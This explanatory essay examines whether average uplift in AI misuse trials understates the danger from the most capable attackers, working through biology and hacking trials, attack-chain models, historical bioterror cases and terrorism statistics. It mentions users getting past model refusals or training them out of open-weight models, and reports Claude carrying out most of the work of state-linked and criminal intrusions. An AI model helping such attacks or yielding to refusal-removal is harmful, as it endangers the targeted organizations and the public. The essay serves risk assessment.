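# Average uplift versus uplift to the most capable and determined attackers

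## What an uplift study measures, and what its average leaves out

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than with only the resources they would otherwise have. This improvement is called uplift. In AI safety, the tasks relate to causing harm, such as planning work with a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these studies because testing the model alone does not show how much it would help the person using it. A model can answer difficult virology questions and still be of little help to someone who does not know what to ask.

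The results of uplift studies inform decisions about releasing a model, and most are averages over participants with little training in the field. Some argue that such an average is a poor measure of the danger, because serious misuse would come from the tail, the small share of possible attackers with the most skill, persistence or resources. To judge that argument, we need to understand what the average contains, and then know something about who attackers are.

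### Two arms and the difference between them

Uplift studies borrow their basic design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, called arms, which do the same tasks, one with the AI system and one without it. Random assignment should make talent and motivation about even across the arms, so if their results differ by more than luck can explain, researchers can attribute the difference to AI access. If participants chose whether to use AI, those who chose it might be keener or more skilled to begin with, and researchers could mistake that advantage for an effect of the AI.

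OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early and clear example, though it tested GPT-4, which has long been superseded. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five written research tasks, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had GPT-4. For accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Each of these differences is an average effect, meaning the mean result of participants with AI access minus the mean result of those without it.

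Many studies record success or failure instead of points. The base rate is then the share of participants who succeed without AI access, and the risk ratio is the success rate with AI access divided by the base rate. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that 6.6 percent of novices completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks with only the internet, compared with 5.2 percent with both the internet and AI. The average effect was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, and the risk ratio was 0.79. A risk ratio means little without its base rate. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 2, but over a thousand attempts the first adds 10 successes and the second adds 400.

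The main difference was not statistically significant in either study. Chance could plausibly have produced the gap in each, but this does not prove that AI has no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval around Hong and colleagues' ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. OpenAI raised a related objection that standard tests guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real effect may do far more harm when a model is dangerous.

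The average also includes people who barely used the tool. OpenAI made using GPT-4 optional, and some participants who had it never used it while others used nothing else. Statisticians therefore separate the effect of offering a treatment from the effect among people who take it up, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, advises reporting both. A determined attacker would presumably be among those who use the tool. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, calls "uplift" a misnomer because the word implies that AI access helps, and not every study finds that it does.

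### The question of marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone could then download, modify and run, needs to know how much publication would add to existing dangers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for assessing this added danger, which it calls marginal risk. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which openly released models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, allow. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The developer has to get the estimate right before publication, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are published.

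The framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including the likely malicious actors and their resources; describes the risk that exists without the open model; describes the existing defenses; looks for evidence of added risk; asks how easily society could defend against that added risk; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps, they judged six incomplete. They said these six could not demonstrate an increase in risk on their own, but did not call them wrong. They also warned that the framework cannot settle a release decision, because it gives no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the dangers.

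An uplift study provides evidence of the risk a new model adds. Its control arm represents the world without that model, so the meaning of the result depends on the choice of control. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 18 percent with an open-weight model already in circulation, and 20 percent with the new model. The new model's uplift over the internet is ten percentage points, but its marginal contribution is two, because an attacker could already get the other eight from the open-weight model. However, a developer who compares each release only with the last may miss a large total increase from many small steps, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. An internet-only arm is also getting harder to keep free of AI, since search engines now build it in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological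 evaluations, lists this difficulty.

Most discussion of marginal risk concerns this choice of baseline. The framework's first step, which requires the analyst to name the actors, gets less attention. An average over the people the researchers managed to recruit does not meet that requirement.

### One person in a hundred

Suppose 100 people attempt a harmful task that all of them would fail without AI. With AI, one is certain to succeed and the other 99 still fail. The success rate rises from 0 to 1 percent, so the average effect is one percentage point. If AI instead gave each person a 1 percent chance of success, the average effect would also be one percentage point.

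*Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates the same point with graphs of four patterns that share an average effect of 0.1: a constant effect, a slightly varying one, a widely varying one, and occasional large effects among people who otherwise gain little. An average can also conceal losses. If some of the hundred could manage the task unaided, AI might help three people who would have failed and mislead two who would have succeeded, and the average would still rise by one point.

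Adding participants is not enough to distinguish an effect concentrated in a few people from one spread evenly across everyone. In a simple trial, each person is assigned to one arm and makes one attempt, which either succeeds or fails. Whether AI makes one person in a hundred certain to succeed or gives everyone a 1 percent chance, a very large trial will show about one success per hundred people in the AI arm and none in the control arm. To separate the two, researchers must either have the same people try repeatedly and see whether the same individuals keep succeeding, or know beforehand what trait distinguishes those individuals and compare people with and without it.

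If all hundred people made one attempt each and every success did the same damage, both patterns would produce one expected success, and the average would be the right number to use. The average misleads when the people who gain most are also more likely to try, try more often, or do more damage when they succeed. For example, the concentrated pattern is more dangerous if the one person who gains is the one who intends to act. But the even pattern can be more dangerous if many attackers keep trying, which the argument about the tail would not lead one to expect. Someone with a 1 percent chance per attempt who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while the 99 people who gain nothing under the concentrated pattern stay at zero however often they try. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and also repeat their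 mistakes.

### What "capable and determined" runs together

The phrase "most capable and determined" covers skill in the field, persistence backed by resources, and skill at using AI. An attacker may have all three or only some of them.

The people with the most skill in the field, the kind that a degree or a job certifies, may not gain the most from AI. Uplift might rise with skill because a trained person can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this when they discuss why novices got so little from models that do well on benchmarks. OpenAI's experts did gain more than its students, but the comparison is unreliable because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. A more recent trial for the UK's AI Security Institute points the other way. In *Investigating the potential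 use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people a series of hacking challenges. On the easiest of three chains of tasks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates were statistically insignificant, and it studied lower-skilled attackers, so its results may not apply to elite hackers.

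Someone who gains little can still be a serious threat. For example, using invented starting points, a technical participant whose chance of success rises from 70 to 75 percent gains much less than a novice whose chance rises from 10 to 28 percent, but is still far more likely to succeed.

Trials tend to hold persistence and resources nearly fixed, including time, money, equipment, helpers and the will to continue after failing. OpenAI's participants worked alone in sessions of at most five hours, and the company acknowledged that real attackers would face no such limit and might work in groups. Only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time, so the limit probably mattered less than the narrowness of the tasks. AI may also make users more persistent. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices' uplift was strongest on the opening questions of each chain, and interpreted this as a mixture of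 basic skills and motivation to continue.

Skill at using AI means knowing how to phrase a request, check an answer, connect the model to other tools and get past a refusal. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day, but very few of its experts did, so the people who knew the most biology had the least practice with the models. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI found that prior experience had no effect on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out. Refusals do at least add work. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Kapoor and colleagues point out that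 a practiced user can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Doing so is part of what evaluators call elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools or further training.

A study that recruits doctoral-level biologists selects for skill in biology, but not for persistence, resources or skill at using AI unless its designers take further steps.

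### Whose uplift does this number describe?

Readers need to check who took part in each study, because a label such as "novice" is not specific enough. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had two groups of novices. One was 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, who did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and Python experience, who did coding tasks, typically one each. Both groups were classed as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. But the second group already knew how to program, so an average for the coding tasks describes programmers who are new to biology.

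*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators state how they define a term like "novice" in practice. Under the reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a properly limited claim states the population, task, kind of AI access, effect size with its confidence interval, human outcome, comparison and period, as well as the point beyond which more evidence is needed. Reported in roughly that form, OpenAI's larger figure is that, among 50 biologists with doctorates working alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, access to a version of GPT-4 without refusals raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale compared with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claims about teams, laboratory work or later models would need more evidence.

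Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, as Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed, so they study students, professionals or specialists whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. The average uplift describes those participants, and applying it to attackers requires evidence that the trial did not collect.

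## Working out which attackers carry the most risk

A trial can show how much AI raises people's chance of success at a task. To turn that into an estimate of danger, an analyst also needs to know how many people of that kind would attempt an attack, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. Multiplying the three gives the harm that AI adds through each group of attackers:

*added harm = number who would try × change in chance of success × harm per success*

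If the argument about the tail is right, a group too small to affect a trial's average could contribute most of the total risk. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the three terms, but rough ones are still useful for working out how large the differences between groups must be for the argument to hold.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) compares the probability and consequences of each possible attack with those of the same attack carried out using AI. AI increases the risk if it raises one of these without lowering the other by more. But the two are connected. Someone planning to contaminate a salad bar might find a more dangerous strain harder to obtain, and the severe illness it caused might bring a stronger public health response. The paper concludes that the data needed to estimate the probabilities are not available,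 so analysts have to rely on expert judgment.

### Why long chains of steps favor strong attackers

An attack usually requires several things to go right, and this affects which attackers matter. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model to compare the many potential attackers with few resources to the few who are very powerful. In their model, an attacker must complete N steps between forming the intention and releasing a biological agent.

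The model's two main inputs are how power is distributed among potential attackers and how power affects an attacker's chance of passing a step. For the first, Sandberg and Nelson assume a power law, in which weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones. For the second, they assume an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat for the weakest attackers, steep in the middle, and almost flat again as success approaches certainty. They also treat the steps as independent, so an attacker with a chance *s* of passing each step has a chance *s*ᴺ of passing all N.

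Whether weak or strong actors carry more risk can depend on how many steps an attack takes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors, each with a 20 percent chance of completing each step, and one strong actor with an 80 percent chance. If an attack takes six steps, the weak actors together produce 0.06 expected successes and the strong actor produces 0.26, so the strong actor is about four times as likely as all the others combined to be the source of a successful attack. If the attack takes only three steps, the weak actors produce 8 expected successes and the strong actor about 0.5.

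Sandberg and Nelson's model also indicates that if a biological attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. An AI tool that does several steps for the user reduces that number. In 2024, *Towards Risk Analysis* judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects AI agents to operate specialized biology software for their users within a few years. That would most help people who cannot operate the software themselves.

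Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one mainly determines who can succeed. Suppose a person has a 90 percent chance at each of five steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the sixth. Making the five easier steps certain would less than double the person's overall chance, while raising the sixth to 1 in 100 would multiply it by ten. An uplift study of an easy step can therefore report a large effect that would make almost no difference to an attack's chance of success. *Towards Risk Analysis* applies this to a six-step chain and judges planning and gathering biological data to be the easy parts. It suggests analysts should pay more attention to AI's effect on the physical work that follows, though it describes its ratings as notional.

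Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that an attacker would need to learn how a newly engineered agent spreads in the real world to cause a global catastrophe with it. He considers this step tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He doubts that AI would help, because the missing information has to come from outside the laboratory. On this view, only malicious actors with large resources would pose such a risk.

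Montague says this departs from Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attributed most of the danger to the many weak actors. They report nearly the opposite in their abstract, except where the chain is short, so the two papers are closer than he suggests. He based his multipliers on reasoning rather than measurement, and they apply to global catastrophes caused by new agents. Many more people could still be able to carry out a smaller attack with a known agent.

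### Early warning and the headcount

Those who want studies to concentrate on trained users also argue that novice uplift could be a late signal. When a model gets better at biology, the people who know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer should benefit first. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete a difficult task with AI, experts may have been using the same capabilities for much longer. A developer that waited for novice uplift before it stopped publishing model weights could already have released several models that help experts.

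This is plausible for hard tasks, where a novice cannot use good advice even when the model gives it. On easier tasks the order can reverse, because trained people can already do them. That may be why novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest chain in Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial. Expert uplift is also hard to use as a warning sign, because a model that is useful for legitimate research will help experts by design. An evaluator has to decide how much help is too much, and that depends on how many experts would misuse the help.

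The main reply to the timing argument is that there are very few such experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the opportunity. Among 300 million Americans, there would be 300 such people. Among the about 200,000 with doctorates in biology, there would be roughly a one in five chance of finding even one.

Which group adds more risk depends on how much AI helps each. The success rates below are invented, and the calculation treats every success as equally harmful.

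| Group | Would-be attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.2 | 5% | 15% | 0.02 |
| Novices, if AI helps them slightly | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Novices, if AI helps them a lot | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.3 |

If AI only doubles the novices' tiny chance, the experts add almost seven times as much risk. If AI raises the novices' chance to 1 in 1,000, the novices add about 15 times as much as the experts. The two groups add equal risk when the novices' chance with AI is about 1 in 13,000. No trial with a few hundred participants could tell these novice success rates apart. We also can't simply use the completion rates from Hong and colleagues' trial as the novices' chance of success, because the researchers provided the laboratory and the tasks covered only part of an attack.

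The figure of one in a million doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is the same for both groups. There are 1,500 Americans for every biology PhD, so experts add more risk only if AI raises their chance of success more than 1,500 times as much as it raises novices'. This condition is easy to meet while novices have almost no chance of success. In the table, the experts' gain of ten percentage points is 10,000 times the smaller novice gain but only about 100 times the larger one, so experts add more risk only in the first case.

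Even if AI made every malicious biologist certain to succeed, there are so few of them that expected successes would rise by only 0.19, which is less than the novices add in the last row. With a 15 percent chance of success, the biologists would again add more expected harm than the novices only if each of their successes were at least about 15 times as harmful as a novice's.

The timing argument and the headcount can therefore both be right, at different levels of AI capability. Most of the added risk may come from experts while AI is of little use to novices, then shift to novices once AI can guide them through the difficult parts. A developer who relies on the earlier finding that experts add most of the risk would need to check that it still holds for each new model.

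### Are skilled people less likely to attack?

The headcount assumes that a biologist is as likely as anyone else to want mass death. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that a person capable of releasing a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. People with the ability may therefore be less likely to have the motive, and he fears that AI will remove this protection by giving the ability to people who already have the motive.

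A correlation between expertise and malice could change which group carries the most risk. If malice were a tenth as common among biologists as in the general population, the expected number of malicious PhDs would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the successes AI adds among them would fall to 0.002. AI would then add more successes, 0.003, even among the novices who gain only slightly from it.

Transformer's article offers some support for this view. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a biological weapon. But this record cannot show that biologists are less malicious than other people. If one person in a million is malicious,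 we would expect only 0.2 malicious people among 200,000 biologists, and therefore very few attacks.

Malice and skill can also go together. A person or group that has already decided to cause harm may get training or recruit trained people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members, and Amodei himself attributes the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefense researcher.

The comparison also depends on persistence. Amodei admits that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process lasting months, even with AI to guide them, but he points out that ideologically motivated terrorists often invest a lot of time and effort. If only a tenth of the 300 malicious novices persisted, the novice figures would fall to 0.0003 and 0.03. The expert figure would then exceed the novice figure by more in the first comparison, but the novice figure would still be slightly higher in the second.

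Some people who want to cause mass harm would never choose a biological weapon. Abi Olvera, drawing on interviews with biosecurity professionals, explains in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that such weapons are hard to time, aim and control. Someone weighing the options would usually prefer a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, and AI can make some of those easier too. Fewer people in both groups would therefore attempt a biological attack, though the reduction may not be equal, because a virologist might be more inclined than most people to use a weapon she understands.

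A doctorate is also a crude measure of capability. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organization, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, then removed those without the right techniques, equipment or ability to work out the method, leaving 6,000 to 10,000. He thought adding the private sector might increase the total by 1.5 to 3 times. Michael Montague, whose threat model excludes almost everyone without large resources, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and ended with 40 to 70.

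The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Sharkey and Montague disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. If one person in a million is malicious, Sharkey's upper academic figure gives 0.01 potential attackers and Montague's gives 0.00007. These people would be much more likely to succeed than an average biology PhD, so we cannot apply the table's 5 and 15 percent to them. But if either estimate is roughly right, hardly any malicious people are ready to attack now, and most of the added risk would have to come from people AI brings up to that level.

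### The most capable attackers may need AI least

A state weapons program already has scientists, laboratories and money. If it has a 95 percent chance of success without AI, AI can add at most five percentage points. This ceiling is a problem for the argument for focusing on the most capable attackers, because they may have the least room to improve.

Sandberg and Nelson's S-shaped curve helps show who might gain most. Suppose an attack has six equally difficult steps, and AI doubles everyone's odds at each one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so someone with an 80 percent chance of completing a step has odds of 4 to 1. Doubling those odds to 8 to 1 raises the chance to 89 percent. The table applies this calculation to four attackers.

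| Chance at each step without AI | Chance at each step with AI | Chance of completing all six without AI | Chance of completing all six with AI | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.0001% | 0.0036% | 0.0035 | 36 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 89% | 26% | 49% | 23 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 94% | 97% | 2.9 | 1.03 |

The attacker who gains the most is good at every step but would still probably fail at one of them. The weakest attacker has by far the highest risk ratio but almost no gain, so ranking groups by risk ratio alone would put them in the wrong order. More generally, if AI gives everyone the same small boost in log-odds at each step, the gain is proportional to *s*ᴺ(1 − *s*), which is greatest when *s* equals N/(N + 1). For six steps, that means an 86 percent chance of success at each step and about a 40 percent chance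 overall.

The number of attackers still matters. If there were 1,500 of the weakest attackers for each person at 80 percent, they would together add 0.05 expected successes, compared with 0.23 from the stronger person. If the attack had only three steps, they would add 7.5, compared with 0.19. The length of the chain therefore affects both who gains from AI and who is likely to succeed without it.

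Assuming that AI gives everyone the same boost overstates how much it helps novices. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has studied Cold War bioweapons programs, says that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

All this points toward the partly trained attacker, someone with real scientific training who lacks particular knowledge or experience. Montague's estimate suggests how many such people AI might affect. He assumed that one in ten people in his starting group has the know-how, one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred has long, unsupervised access. If AI gave everyone in that group the know-how and changed nothing else, his 40 to 70 capable people would become 400 to 700. In Sharkey's estimate, about a third of those with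 the skills and equipment would work out the method alone, so the same help would roughly triple his total. Neither calculation includes the general public, because AI cannot give them a laboratory. But AI might ease some practical limits, since Olvera notes that it can also help people plan and obtain supplies.

AI can increase the harm an attacker causes even when the attacker's chance of success is already near the ceiling. Moulange said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he worries about AI helping even Russia to build worse biological weapons than any seen so far. Suppose AI raised a state program's chance of success from 95 to 97 percent and doubled the harm from 100 units to 200. Expected harm would rise from 95 to 194 units, mostly because of the greater harm from a successful attack. The formula at the start of this section would miss most of that increase, because it assumes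 that AI leaves the harm and the number of attempts unchanged. A more complete calculation multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, once with AI and once without it, then takes the difference. A trial that records only success or failure would also miss the increase in harm.

Whether AI can raise the harm in this way is uncertain. In 2024, *Towards Risk Analysis* called the idea largely unproven and saw no reason to think AI could produce a design that enough rounds of conventional engineering could not. Moulange points to later work in which researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, some of which outperformed the best known natural ones. This is evidence of a real capability, but in viruses that do not infect people. A state would also need a reason to use such a weapon. Moulange accepts that the intent to cause mass harm with biology is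 rare, but cites the Soviet program as evidence that it exists.

### Who worries about which attackers

Several biosecurity specialists are more concerned about trained people than about novices. Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author and now director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests in the Hindustan Times article that people with advanced biology degrees may have a better chance of gaining from AI. Her colleague Moulange thinks the field has been too fixated on novices and has focused on the wrong threat actors, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated actors.

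These views deserve weight, but part of the reasoning behind them is incomplete. Transformer's article explains the concern by noting that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. That is surely true, but the comparison leaves out how many people of each kind there are and how much of the postdoc's chance of success comes from AI.

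Amodei is mainly concerned about a future in which AI can guide almost anyone through the whole process, which corresponds to the case where the novices' chance reaches 1 in 1,000 or more. He writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and worries that there may be many of them. He adds that AI may also let experts cause destruction on an even larger scale.

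Amodei's description of AI's abilities at the time of writing is closer to the specialists' concern. He reports that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He gives no base rate, however, and in the headcount example a doubling adds only 0.003 successes among novices. He also believes that models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the entire process. That person is partly trained, so much of his disagreement with the specialists may be about how soon AI will be able to do the same for everyone else.

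There is little direct evidence about which group gains most. Joe Torres, a researcher on Hong and colleagues' trial, thinks its results should temper concern about people with no scientific background. But he told the Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI has its greatest effect when used by experienced laboratory scientists or by "AI power users", who are skilled at getting the most from models. If it is the power users, some of the most dangerous people may have little training in biology, and a count of biology PhDs would miss them.

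## Checking the argument against real attackers

The success rates in the headcount were invented, so it helps to look at who has carried out real attacks. If the argument about the tail is right, skilled and persistent people should be behind most of the serious ones. Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so the record is short. The non-state cases discussed most often are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001.

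### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few non-state groups have had. By the early 1990s its members included a chemist with a master's degree and a biologist with graduate training in virology, and estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. The cult spent several years trying to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and it released the resulting material in and around Tokyo. These releases caused no known deaths. Scientists who later studied the anthrax from a 1993 release identified it as a weakened strain used in animal vaccines.

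The cult did more harm with chemical weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50 others. Even then, it did badly at the last stage. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release the chemical.

Aum's history supports the view that an ambitious weapons program needs trained people and money. It also shows that these are not enough, since the cult had both and its biological program still failed. Its scientists resemble the partly trained attackers who gained most in the earlier calculation, but it is unclear whether a language model would have got them past the steps where they failed. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack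 is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. An uplift study confined to laboratory tasks would not test the operational stage, where Aum's sarin attack fell short.

The anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had sent them on his own. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011, a National Academies committee said the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the spores came from a flask that Ivins kept, but could not establish their origin on its own. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

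If the FBI was right, one expert working alone carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum's whole biological program failed to do. But he already had the knowledge, the equipment and the bacteria, so the letters are evidence that a skilled insider is dangerous, but not that AI would make such a person much more so.

People with modest training have also caused harm. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella, and a nurse led the biological work. The attack harmed far more people than the anthrax letters but, unlike them, killed no one.

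These cases are too few to show what share of dangerous people are trained. Even if half the people capable of a serious attack were untrained, two cases picked at random would both involve trained people a quarter of the time.

### A few attacks do most of the harm

There is much more data on terrorism in general, where most attackers use guns and bombs. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed about four people on average, but the worst, on the World Trade Center in 2001, killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data.

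Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because events far above the average are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The tail here consists of the largest attacks, not the most capable attackers. Clauset and colleagues found that, above a threshold of 12 deaths, the frequency of attacks that kill *x* people is roughly proportional to *x* to the power −2.38. On this curve, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 24 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. About 6 percent of the deadly attacks reached the threshold, and if the curve is right, those attacks caused more than half of all the deaths.

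Its exact shape is uncertain. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) removed the September 11 attacks from a record of 13,274 deadly events, repeatedly resampled the rest, and fitted curves to the largest ones. From these curves, they estimated that an event as large as September 11 had an 11 to 35 percent chance of occurring over the whole period. They could not tell statistically whether the power law fitted better than two alternatives, although the 2007 study had rejected one of them, the log-normal curve. An attack that large was therefore not extremely unlikely, but estimates of its probability from 40 years of data vary by a factor of three.

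Averages and standard models hide this pattern. When Clauset and colleagues tried to predict deaths per attack from political and economic conditions in the target country, their model never predicted 10 or more deaths.

The data on chemical and biological attacks are too thin to show how concentrated the harm is. The 2007 study includes only 19 such attacks, with about 5,200 people killed or injured, and attributes 5,012 of those casualties, or 96 percent, to the Tokyo subway attack. But Clauset and colleagues warn that the Tokyo figure is too high. With the 64 deaths and severe injuries that Transformer reports, Tokyo's share falls to about a quarter, although this count leaves out milder injuries.

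### Why unequal harm does not prove unequal skill

A simple model by Clauset and colleagues shows that equally skilled attackers can produce the same pattern, so these figures don't establish that a few exceptional attackers cause most of the harm. In the model, attackers who plan for longer can do more harm, but they are also more likely to be stopped by the police or to give up. If each extra month of planning doubled the casualties but ended half of the remaining plans, attacks planned for ten months would be about 1,000 times as deadly as attacks carried out at once, and about 1,000 times as rare.

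More generally, if casualties grow at a rate *g* as planning continues and plans end at a rate *d*, then:

*frequency of attacks with x casualties ∝ 1 / x^(1 + d/g)*

An exponent of 2.38 means plans end 1.38 times as fast as casualties grow. The formula has no term for differences in skill between attackers.

Skill could still affect either rate, since a careful attacker may avoid arrest for longer. But the model accounts for persistence more clearly, because in it the deadliest attacks are those planned for longest. Clauset and colleagues contrast the September 11 attacks, in preparation since about 1996, with the failed London attacks of 21 July 2005, which they believed were a copycat effort begun only two weeks earlier.

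Their data also allow a rough comparison by determination. Suicide attacks with explosives killed or injured 41 people on average, compared with 14 for other attacks with explosives. The two groups differ in willingness to die, but they may also differ in targets and tactics, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to determination.

A more direct test is whether stronger groups carry out deadlier attacks. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) examined nearly 400 groups and found no evidence for the idea that large groups kill more people per attack because they have more money and skilled labor. Deaths per attack did not depend on a group's size or on how many attacks it had already carried out. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people overall because they attacked more often.

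This is evidence against the idea that resources make each attack deadlier. It is weaker evidence about training, because Clauset and Gleditsch looked at each group's size and past attacks, not what its members knew. A trial with one attempt per participant would also not measure the advantage these groups get from attacking more often.

Clauset and Gleditsch explained the link between group size and attack frequency by arguing that attacks take human labor, so a group must grow to attack more often. They thought cyberattacks might be a partial exception because computers could do some of the work, though in 2009 they still expected attackers to need some human labor.

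### What developers have seen

AI has since taken over much of that labor. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes produced login details that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results.

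GTG-1002 seemed to support the argument about the most capable and determined attackers, since a well-resourced team had built a system that most attackers did not have, but the method spread within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes state spies, criminals and lone individuals using AI in similar ways, some of them with attack software that anyone can download.

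The attackers in the report had very different backgrounds. An operation that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organizations. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a school of computing, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone with stolen access keys, targeted 42 organizations and got inside at least 14.

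Anthropic concludes that state attackers now differ from others more in intent than in sophistication. If that is right, AI may be adding most to the danger from people who previously lacked a skilled team. But the evidence does not fully support Anthropic's conclusion. Nobody compared these attackers with similar people who had no AI, and the report does not establish how skilled the hacktivist was before using Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in website software. AI may have made an amateur formidable, or it may have helped a capable programmer work faster. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they cannot show how common each kind of attacker is.

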